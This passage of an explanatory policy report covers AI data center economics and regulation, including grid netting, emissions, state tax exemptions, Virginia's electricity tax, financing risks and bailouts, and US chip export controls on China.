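Many developers that generate their own power also want a grid connection for backup. Under a practice called netting, a customer subtracts its own generation from its demand before the utility calculates its charges. A data center that uses 300 megawatts and generates 250 would pay for only 50, though it may need all 300 from the grid if its generators fail. PJM has proposed limiting the subtraction to 50 megawatts, so the same site would pay for 250. Some existing contracts and plants that also supply heat would be exempt. The limit would make partial reliance on the grid more expensive and might persuade some developers to leave the grid entirely.

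On-site gas generation keeps some costs off other people's bills, but it still produces emissions. A data center's climate effect depends on which power plants run more because of it, and the grid's average mix is a poor guide to that. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, note that American grids frequently meet extra demand with gas and, less often, coal. They put emissions at 885 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour for gas and 2,089 for coal, measured over 100 years. A 100-megawatt site running all year would cause about 350,000 metric tons of emissions if powered by gas and 830,000 if powered by coal.

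On-site gas could be cleaner than a grid connection where coal plants would otherwise run harder, but dirtier where the developer could have added new wind or solar power. Small turbines also usually burn more fuel per megawatt-hour than large combined-cycle plants. Flexible service can also increase pollution if data centers respond to every shortage by starting diesel generators, which emit 1,714 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a lot of nitrogen oxides close to where people live.

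### Could clean power make AI grow faster?

*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to show when requiring data centers to bring clean power fails to cut emissions without limiting AI. In the model, a government first chooses how much renewable capacity to make available, and a developer then chooses how capable an AI system to build. Energy use rises faster than capability. In one version of the formula, doubling capability takes four times as much energy.

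The outcome depends on how much customers will pay for the better system. If it is worth at least four times as much to them, the developer keeps scaling up and burns fossil fuel when the clean power runs out. Extra renewable capacity can then support a larger AI system without ending the use of fossil fuel. If the better system is worth less than that, energy costs limit how far the developer scales, and enough new renewable capacity can supply all of its power.

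Gui and Dai think the first case may describe today's frontier. They add that worsening climate damage could make it last longer, because people would value AI more for coping with floods and heat. Competition between developers can help by shrinking profit margins and making companies care more about energy costs, but not if the market is large enough to keep margins high.

The model is highly simplified, with one planning period and a government that maximizes social welfare. Its price mechanism is also probably weak at present, because a shortage of grid connections limits developers more than the price of power does. A clean plant that lets a data center open two years earlier could therefore enlarge the buildout much more than cheaper power would. A rule that requires enough new clean generation for each new data center, as Ireland's partly does, would limit the growth in emissions.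 It would slow the buildout only if developers couldn't find that generation quickly.

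## Can taxes, subsidies and financial rules redirect capital?

Data center owners spend far more on computing hardware than on electricity, so a state can raise much more by taxing servers than by adding a little to the price of power. But 38 American states waive at least some sales tax on what data centers buy, according to *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* (Levy, 2026).

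### What the exemptions cost

Virginia's sales tax is at least 5.3 percent, according to WTOP News' *Virginia has a data center boon* (2026). A company exempt from the tax therefore saves at least $53 million when it buys $1 billion of servers there, and it saves again each time it replaces them. To qualify for the exemption, a company generally has to invest $150 million and create at least 50 jobs, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025).

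An exemption without a cap costs more as companies buy more, and many states wrote theirs before anyone expected purchases on today's scale. In 2024, Ohio projected that its exemption would cost $136 million in the 2025 fiscal year, but it later reported a cost of nearly $1.6 billion for 2025. Virginia's exemption costs about the same. Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* gives an estimate of $2.5 billion for Georgia in 2026, including local taxes.

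These figures overstate what a state would gain by repealing its exemption, because some companies would build elsewhere and pay it nothing. They also capture little of the benefits. Mountain Media News' *Workers, Speaker Scott criticize plan to axe data center tax exemption* reports that Virginia's data centers created 2,807 net new jobs in fiscal 2024 and 2025, while the state gave up more than $3.2 billion, or about $1.1 million per job. The job count leaves out most of the construction work, and electricians' unions lobbied to keep the exemption because of that work.

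### Which states changed course in 2026

Several states stopped offering data center tax breaks to new projects in 2026. Parchem (2026), in *Legislation and Administrative Actions Imposing Limitations on Data Center Development*, finds that these measures generally let approved projects keep their tax breaks. But Washington State also ended part of its exemption for existing data centers, according to The Spokesman-Review's *WA data centers lose tax exemptions starting July 1*.

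| State | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Arizona | No exemptions for new data centers from July 2026 until mid-2029 |
| Illinois | No new incentive agreements from July 2026 |
| Ohio | No new exemptions while a legislative committee studies the industry |
| Oregon | A one-year moratorium on data center tax breaks |
| Utah | A ban on new local incentives for very large data centers from May 2027 |
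| Washington | A 6.5 percent sales tax on replacement equipment and its installation |
| Virginia | Exemption kept, with a new tax on data centers' electricity |
| Pennsylvania | Exemption kept |

Arizona's governor signed the freeze on June 13, eighteen days before it took effect. The Copper Courier reports that applications surged, many of them for additional buildings at existing data centers. A state can avoid such a rush by setting the cutoff for the day it announces the change.

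Washington's 6.5 percent tax applies to servers, whose chips wear out faster than buildings. An owner who has already paid for a site and a grid connection has to buy new servers every few years, and moving to avoid the tax would mean giving up the site. The governor's office expects the change to raise $60 million a year. A Republican senator warned in February that it would put Washington at a disadvantage to Oregon, but Oregon suspended its own tax breaks the following month.

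Pennsylvania's July budget kept the state's data center tax exemption, which should cost $2 billion by mid-2031, according to Huangpu (2026). *What to know about Pennsylvania’s data center tax exemption* (Liber, Ramm and colleagues, 2026) maps 16 data center locations with exemption certificates.

More repeals may follow. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* describes a bipartisan attempt in Michigan to repeal an exemption that dates only from 2024. Times Leader's *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, supported abolishing his state's exemption during the campaign. Texas waives a 6.25 percent tax for large projects. MultiState notes that Governor Greg Abbott pledged to work for repeal before he lost, and Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers*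 reports that his successor, Gina Hinojosa, also wants repeal.

### Do exemptions decide where companies build?

In its 2019 report *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives*, Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) estimated that 90 percent of the investment by data center companies that used the exemption would not have come to the state without it. The economist Timothy Bartik found a much smaller effect for incentives in general. He reviewed 34 estimates and concluded that typical incentives change 2 to 25 percent of location decisions, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?*

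Both can be right, because data centers are unusually mobile. Bartik's range covers many industries, and a factory or office may need to be near suppliers or workers. A data center can often serve customers from another state, and servers make up most of its cost. TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* cites an estimate that losing the exemption could raise equipment costs by 7 percent or more. That increase can be enough to move a project if dozens of other states still offer the exemption.

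Suppose two states are equally good places for ten data centers. Each data center would bring its host state $60 million in wages, property taxes and other benefits, plus $40 million in sales tax if the state collects it. The companies build five in each state if both states have the same sales tax policy. If only one state exempts data centers from sales tax, the companies build all ten there.

| Policy | Benefit to State A | Benefit to State B |
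|---|---|---|
| Both collect the tax | $500 million | $500 million |
| Only State A has an exemption | $600 million | $0 |
| Both have an exemption | $300 million | $300 million |

When both states have an exemption, an auditor in State A can correctly report that the state would lose every project if it alone ended its exemption. But all ten data centers would open under any of these policies, and the two exemptions together cost the states $400 million. The states could avoid this loss by repealing their exemptions at about the same time, though each would then be tempted to bring its own back.

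JLARC's 90 percent estimate is probably too high for 2026. It predates the shortage of grid connections, and in the Carnegie Endowment's model a year's delay costs a developer more than losing state tax incentives. Data center representatives unanimously told JLARC for its 2024 report that ending the exemption would hurt Virginia, according to News-Press NOW, but they had an interest in saying so. The report gave legislators the option of letting the exemption expire in 2035 to slow the industry's growth, according to the Virginia Association of Counties.

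### Virginia's tax on electricity

Virginia's Senate voted in early 2026 to end the exemption. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said this would "effectively halt investment," while Republican Senator Richard Stuart said it wouldn't slow the industry "one iota." E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* explains that the industry's threat to leave had weakened somewhat because other states were considering restrictions too. The House wanted to keep the exemption, and in June the two chambers compromised on a tax that Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) calls unprecedented.

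The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 through June 2028. It also covers electricity from a data center's own generators, so a developer can't avoid the tax by burning gas on site. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest in proportion to what each operator paid.

A 100-megawatt site running at full power would owe about $9.6 million a year. Two years of the tax would equal about 0.2 percent of the site's value in the Carnegie model, so the tax is very unlikely to drive anyone away. The industry reaches the cap of $600 million a year when it uses about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a constant draw of 6.2 gigawatts. If it used twice as much, it would still pay $600 million, and the rate after refunds would fall to about 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour.

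The cap makes sense only if the tax is meant to raise revenue. Such a tax works best when companies don't change their behavior. A tax meant to reduce electricity use would need to keep charging for each additional kilowatt-hour, and its revenue would shrink as consumption fell. Virginia's tax raises up to $600 million a year from an industry whose exemption costs the state $1.6 billion, but it gives companies little reason to build less.

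### Federal write-offs and chip tariffs

In 2025 Congress restored full expensing, also known as bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. With a 21 percent corporate tax rate, a company that buys $100 million of servers saves $21 million in tax immediately. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the savings would be worth about $18.8 million today, at a discount rate of 6 percent. Expensing is therefore worth about 2 percent of the purchase price, which is why ending it hardly changes the value of a project in the Carnegie model.

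The effect on cash is much larger. *AI First*, an advocacy report by Yau, Haugen and colleagues, calculates that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together avoided $50 billion of federal tax in 2025. Deducting the full price of servers immediately only postpones tax, because it leaves nothing to deduct later. But a company that keeps growing can postpone the tax every year and needs to borrow less in the meantime.

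Expensing becomes a real subsidy when a company borrows. With an immediate deduction, the government in effect pays 21 percent of a project's cost and takes 21 percent of its returns. A project that only just covers its cost of capital then owes no tax in present value. If the company also deducts the interest on its loans, the project reduces the tax on the company's other profits. The 2025 law also allowed larger interest deductions. Congress could make companies choose between the two deductions. House Republicans proposed something similar in their 2016 tax plan, which combined full expensing with an end to net interest deductions.

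The federal government has also mostly spared data centers from tariffs. The broad tariffs of 2025 did not apply to computer equipment. When President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips in January 2026, he exempted chips for American data centers. A tariff without that exemption would raise revenue and might encourage companies to manufacture more chips in the United States. It would also make data centers more expensive to build in the United States but not in Canada or Finland, so some of the buildout would move abroad.

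### Taxing compute, tokens or profits

Taxes on wages and other personal income supply most federal revenue, so revenue could shrink if AI replaced many workers. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose relying mainly on consumption taxes if AI displaces human labor. They would tax AI systems directly later, when largely autonomous systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources themselves. By that reasoning, a general compute tax is not the obvious first step.

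An older argument against taxing business inputs such as compute comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (1971) that, under certain conditions, a government does better to tax final consumption. A hospital that pays a tax on compute may keep using a slower method even when AI would be cheaper before tax. This objection weakens if compute causes harm that its users don't pay for, because a tax can then make them take the harm into account.

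A compute tax could substantially reduce a site's value. The Carnegie model assumes that a chip rents for $10 an hour. If the government took $1 of that and the owner couldn't pass the tax on to customers, revenue would fall by 10 percent and the site's value by about 17 percent, or $1.7 billion. That is roughly three times the cost of a year's delay. The site would still be worth more than $8 billion, so most owners would pay the tax and build anyway, unless they could avoid it by building in another country.

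Some proposals would tax tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and produces. A tax on token sales would apply to customers' use but not to training, so it would do little to restrain a developer that trained a powerful model for its own research. Tokens are also awkward to count, because models divide text differently and may generate thousands of tokens that the customer never sees. A sales tax on the price of the service would be easier to collect.

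An excess-profits tax falls only on returns above what investors need to earn. A simple version lets a company deduct all its investment immediately (expensing) but not its interest. Since the government shares the costs and the profits in the same proportion, a project worth building before the tax is still worth building after it. The tax is therefore a good way to raise revenue but not to slow the buildout. In practice, it would discourage some risky projects unless the government also refunded losses, and companies would try to report their profits in lower-tax countries.

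None of these taxes distinguishes a dangerous training run from an ordinary use of the same chips. A legislature could discourage the largest runs by taxing compute above a threshold, but it would need to know how much compute each developer used, and it might find a direct limit simpler. If the harm comes from strain on the grid, taxing electricity during the hours when power is scarce makes more sense.

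### How companies finance the buildout

Hyperscalers long paid for data centers with cash from their other businesses, but their spending has been growing faster than that cash. They have to cover any shortfall with savings, new shares or borrowing, which gives financial regulators more influence.

A company can avoid borrowing in its own name by leasing, as Oracle does at Abilene. Meta arranged a more complicated deal in October 2025 for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl took 80 percent of a $27 billion venture that builds the campus and leases it to Meta. Meta can leave after four years, but it guaranteed investors part of the campus's value if it does. The venture owes the debt, but Meta carries much of the risk because of this guarantee.

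Much of this money is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. These funds get much of their money from insurers and pension plans, so policyholders may have lent to data centers without knowing it.

Other lenders accept chips as collateral. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, borrowed $2.3 billion this way in 2023. Suppose a lender advances $70 million on $100 million of chips and the borrower repays $14 million a year, plus interest. After two years, the borrower owes $42 million. If a new generation of chips has cut the resale value to $35 million by then, a default would cost the lender $7 million. A default is most likely when demand for compute is weak, and the chips would then sell for even less. Chen cites the financial analyst Advait Arun's warning about "structurally compressed profits and rapidly depreciating collateral."

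Suppliers also invest in their own customers. Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. In 2026 it invested $30 billion instead. Such a deal can make sense if OpenAI earns enough to keep buying chips. But it makes Nvidia's sales a less reliable sign of what users will pay, and if OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose both its investment and a major customer.

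Financial authorities had noticed these links before the heaviest borrowing began. The Federal Reserve's November 2025 *Financial Stability Report* said that market participants considered a turn in sentiment toward AI a significant risk. A month later, the Bank of England reported that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with outside investors supplying about half, mostly as debt. It warned that lenders' losses could spread if AI share prices fell sharply. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would cut global growth by 0.4 percentage points.

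### Is $650 billion a year enough?

J.P. Morgan estimated that AI products would have to generate $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to give investors a 10 percent return on $5 trillion of investment. Chen cites this figure, which may be too low, to show how much has to go right for investors to earn that return.

A 10 percent return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, so J.P. Morgan's figure of $650 billion leaves $150 billion to run the data centers and replace their equipment. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware makes up 68 percent of a site's cost, or $3.4 trillion of the total. If the hardware lasts six years, its owners need about $780 billion a year to recover that cost and earn a 10 percent return. Earning the same return on the other $1.6 trillion, for buildings and power equipment, takes at least $160 billion a year even if those assets last forever. Electricity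 adds about $70 billion a year at Epoch AI's prices. The total is about $1 trillion a year, roughly 50 percent more than J.P. Morgan's figure.

This calculation depends on how long the chips last and what their replacements cost. If the chips lasted nine years, owners would need about $820 billion a year. New generations of chips have usually delivered the same computing power for much less money. If that continued, replacing chips would cost less, but owners would also have to charge lower rent.

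At current rental prices, a $5 trillion investment would easily cover its cost. It would buy about 114 gigawatts at $44 billion per gigawatt. The Carnegie model's assumptions imply that these sites would at first take in about $1.9 trillion a year, with the chips in use 70 percent of the time. But current prices reflect a shortage, and this much new capacity would probably lower them. Some of the companies renting the chips are also paying with investors' money. In the long run, the investment pays off only if customers outside the industry spend enough on AI to cover the full cost.

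### Disclosure and lending rules

Regulators can start by making the risks easier to see. A company can owe billions under leases that haven't begun, purchase contracts and guarantees like Meta's, and investors have to piece these together from separate notes in its accounts. Securities regulators could require a single table of these commitments, along with any money the company has invested in its own customers. This would help lenders charge risky borrowers more.

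Banks and insurers could also report their exposure by the tenant that ultimately pays the rent. A bank that lends to five developers may believe it has spread its risk, even if all five depend on rent from OpenAI. A limit on exposure to any one tenant would protect the bank better than a limit on exposure to each developer.

Higher capital requirements make a bank fund more of its lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Suppose a bank has to fund a $1 billion data center loan with $150 million of shareholders' money instead of $100 million. If shareholders expect to earn seven percentage points more than the bank pays on its debt, the change costs the bank $3.5 million a year. To cover that, it would need to charge the developer about 0.35 percentage points more interest. Few developers would cancel a profitable site over that increase, so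 the rule would mainly make the bank safer and would do little to slow the buildout.

Stricter bank rules may also send borrowers to private credit funds. That can be an improvement, because a fund's investors often can't withdraw their money suddenly the way bank depositors can. The shift helps less if the fund has borrowed from the same bank, or if a life insurer holds most of the loan. In the United States, states regulate insurers, so state capital rules for insurers would need to change at the same time as federal bank rules.

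### Loan guarantees and their conditions

A government that guarantees a loan promises to pay the lender if the borrower can't. If the guarantee cuts the interest rate on a $10 billion loan from 9 percent to 6, the borrower saves $300 million a year. The public may never pay anything, but it carries a risk that private lenders would have charged for.

Governments can easily waste guarantees and cheap loans on projects that would have gone ahead anyway. Economists call this an inframarginal subsidy. In November 2025, the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Constellation had announced the restart more than a year earlier, after Microsoft agreed to buy the power for 20 years. The loan lowered Constellation's financing costs, but the project probably didn't depend on it.

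A loan guarantee would be better used to finance something the public wants but lenders avoid, such as a transmission line with room for future customers. The government could also charge for the risk. When it guaranteed up to $1.5 billion of loans to the carmaker Chrysler under a 1979 law, it demanded concessions from workers and lenders and took rights to buy Chrysler shares. Chrysler repaid the loans early, and the government sold those rights for about $311 million. An AI company might similarly have to accept outside safety audits or reserve compute for public research. The government has to write such conditions into the guarantee before signing it, because the borrower has little reason to agree to them afterwards.

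### Why refusing a bailout is hard

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested on November 5, 2025, that a federal guarantee, or "backstop," could make it cheaper to borrow money for chips. The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Friar said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, but acknowledged that it had discussed guarantees for chip factories.

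Sacks's argument holds if one developer fails because its competitors are better. It is less convincing if demand for AI disappoints and several developers, their landlords and their lenders get into financial trouble at the same time. Officials would then face falling share prices, unfinished sites and insurers with large losses. Yau and colleagues argue that the government has also come to treat AI as "too strategic to fail," since it describes the technology as essential to national security.

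The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government may do best to announce a strict policy in advance, but later find it better to abandon that policy. Investors can foresee this, and if they expect a rescue, they lend at lower interest rates, which makes the buildout larger and a rescue more likely. In September 2008, the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, but a day later the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan.

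A declaration against bailouts, such as the resolution House progressives introduced in October 2026, can't bind a later Congress. Governments can make a refusal to bail companies out more believable by making failure less damaging. Limits on banks' and insurers' exposure would help, as would a plan to keep essential services running while a bankrupt company's data centers pass to new owners. The servers still work after their owner goes bankrupt, so the government can let shareholders and lenders take their losses and still lend briefly to keep a hospital's software online.

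### Where the money would go instead

Taxes and lending rules can drive money out of data centers without determining where it goes next. A hyperscaler that cancels a site might buy back its own shares, and the shareholders might invest the proceeds in government bonds or foreign companies. A pension fund that stops lending to developers might buy other corporate debt. Even if every American lender withdrew, foreign investors such as Abu Dhabi's MGX could replace some of the money.

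Building fewer data centers would also free electricians, transformers and gas turbines for housing, factories and ordinary power plants. They would move to those uses only where someone had a project ready and could pay for it. AI chip factories are harder to put to other uses.

Yau and colleagues want a public investment authority to finance clean energy and other social needs, though they concede that mobilizing enough capital is "tremendously difficult". A tax could supply part of the authority's budget. Virginia's $600 million a year would be a large sum for a state program, but it is less than 0.1 percent of what the four hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026.

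Stricter financial rules would probably change who owns the buildout before they changed how much gets built. Developers such as Crusoe and CoreWeave rely heavily on loans, while Microsoft and Alphabet can pay for much of their own construction. If credit became expensive, the richest companies could buy sites and chips from weaker competitors at a discount, as long as they still expected demand to grow.

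## Can chip controls constrain chosen countries and firms?

Taxes, permits and lending rules mostly affect whoever builds in a given place. Export controls, which require a government license to sell listed goods abroad, let the United States decide which foreign companies get advanced AI chips. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can find other buyers for chips it can't sell to China. The controls therefore affect who has compute, and where, more than how much the world builds.

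### Why Washington can control chips

Chips are easier to control than software, which anyone can copy and send across a border in seconds. A developer needs thousands of chips to train a competitive model, and a handful of companies make nearly all of them.

Washington uses its foreign direct product rule to claim authority over the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan. The rule extends American export law to foreign goods made with certain American technology. TSMC complies because it depends on American equipment. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the law still applies after a foreign company builds the chip into its own server.

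### How a license rule works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues the licenses. Suppose a Malaysian company orders 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips for a data center.

BIS looks first at the chip's performance. It multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the size, in bits, of the numbers it handles, and calls the result total processing performance (TPP). An H200 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The main threshold for data center chips is 4,800.

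Whether a sale needs a license also depends on the buyer's location and ownership. Before November 2026, sellers needed a license to ship such chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply any company, anywhere, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country. Selling to a Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba therefore required a license, but selling to an independent Malaysian company did not. If the independent company re-exported its chips to China, it would need a license even if no American company was involved in the sale.

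Remote rental left a large gap in the controls. Epoch AI notes that it was generally legal for a Chinese developer to use the 2,000 chips over the internet while they stayed in Malaysia. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

BIS narrowed this gap in November 2026. A seller now needs a license if it knows that a foreign data center will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also applies if the data center takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. Data centers that already had one got 90 days to obtain a license. BIS exempted computing used only for commercial recommendation systems,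 such as those of online shops.

BIS also began requiring licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Tencent president Martin Lau said the new rule "sets everyone back in China," according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

The threshold counts capacity at one data center or at several that share work. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. That would be awkward for training one large model but adequate for answering customers' questions. An export rule also does not obviously cover chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States.

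### From the first ban to paid sales

The first AI chip controls, in October 2022, limited a chip's performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections but otherwise similar capabilities. A year later, BIS replaced the connection-speed limit with a limit on performance per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

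In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, to its export controls. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes that the rules were meant to delay both China's advanced AI and its chip industry.

The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 would have applied worldwide. It divided countries into three groups, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Buyers in 18 allied countries had no limit on quantity, while China and other countries under arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Every other country got a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

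Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. His administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025, then allowed them after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. By late August the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). In December Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes as roughly six times as powerful as the H20.

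The government's share of the H200 sales comes from Trump's 25 percent tariff on imported chips. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing before they go to China. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026) reports that BIS dropped its presumption of denial for these chips in January 2026 and now reviews each application on its merits. Nvidia may send China at most half as many H200s as it sells to American customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

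By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Lau and colleagues report this from licensing records that a House committee chairman released. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October. In November, it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

### The year-end defense bill

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the president. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that by December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had cleared three chip bills for inclusion in the annual defense authorization act. Congress had not yet voted on the act, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

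| Bill | What it would do | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months; limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers | Presidential discretion; remote rental |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Smuggling |
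| Match Act | Have officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools, then apply American controls to allied companies | China's own chip production |

The January version of the AI Overwatch Act also let Congress block a license by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A president could veto such a resolution, so the fixed ban would constrain him more. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill in January. By November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House had contributed language on overseas data centers but had not endorsed the bills.

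### Smuggling and location checks

A license rule works only if BIS can find out where the chips go. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats the difference as consistent with smuggling, though trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The central estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in China.

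Allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and a major Nvidia customer, suggest that enforcement can be slow. Lau and colleagues write that, according to the New York Times, Commerce agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, until November 23, 2026. If the allegations are true, any chips that reached China had been working there for at least a year by then.

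Location checks could reveal a diversion sooner. In one design, a trusted server sends a coded message that only a particular chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from Beijing, but not one building from the next. If a chip stopped replying, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

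An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its own tracking software, Eastland reports.

Tracking a chip doesn't reveal who is renting it. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the models' developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, but can't show whether the developers used smuggled chips or rented them abroad.

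### How much compute China has

By Epoch AI's count, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

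*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts total sales since 2022 at 20 million H100-equivalents, so China's 10 percent is about 2 million. The 880,000 chips that BIS approved would have increased that by more than 40 percent. These figures leave out rented compute, but the same analysis estimates that Chinese companies could be renting 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud providers don't publish the number.

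ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of 2.7 million, including estimated rental from Western clouds. A cross-check based on workloads came to 2.8 million, so actual rental appears to be near the bottom of the range. If it were near the top, most of the compute Chinese developers use would be outside China.

### Why the lag is only months

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than one would expect from these shares of compute. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, in five fields including mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. On CAISI's scale, the odds of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solving a given problem were roughly twelve times DeepSeek's.

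DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included problems that weren't public, which makes it harder for a developer to train for the test.

Suppose a leading project's compute doubles every seven months, the growth rate Epoch AI found for the largest data center. A project with a seventh as much compute would then reach the same level about 20 months later. An eight-month lag would mean the leader had only about 2.2 times as much compute.

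The national figures are misleading partly because individual companies train models, and American compute is split among many companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. China could narrow this gap by pooling its chips in one project. But even the five- to tenfold difference between the two companies implies a lag of 16 to 23 months on the same assumption, so the split can't be the whole explanation.

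Countries and firms that are behind in AI need less compute to reach a given capability than the leaders did. They can learn from published research, train on the outputs of better models and use methods that have since become more efficient. They can also get compute by renting chips or buying smuggled ones.

Supporters and opponents of controls draw opposite conclusions from the eight-month lag. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay. By that reasoning, free access to Nvidia's chips would remove China's main handicap. Opponents can answer that eight months is little to show for more than three years of restrictions. Jensen Huang points out that about half the world's AI researchers are in China and argues that they should build on American technology, Observer reports.

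The measured lag can't settle the dispute, because nobody knows how large it would have been without controls. It also compares only the best models and leaves out how many customers a country's companies can serve. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A shortage of compute may partly explain the gap, but so could low prices in China. An eight-month lead helps safety only if American developers use some of it to take precautions, and competition with one another gives them a reason not to.

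### Beijing's own restrictions

China's government has turned down many of the chips that Washington was willing to sell. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that in August 2025 it told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips over security concerns, which left an order of about 700,000 H20s unresolved. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large imports. Those H200s provide almost as much compute as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

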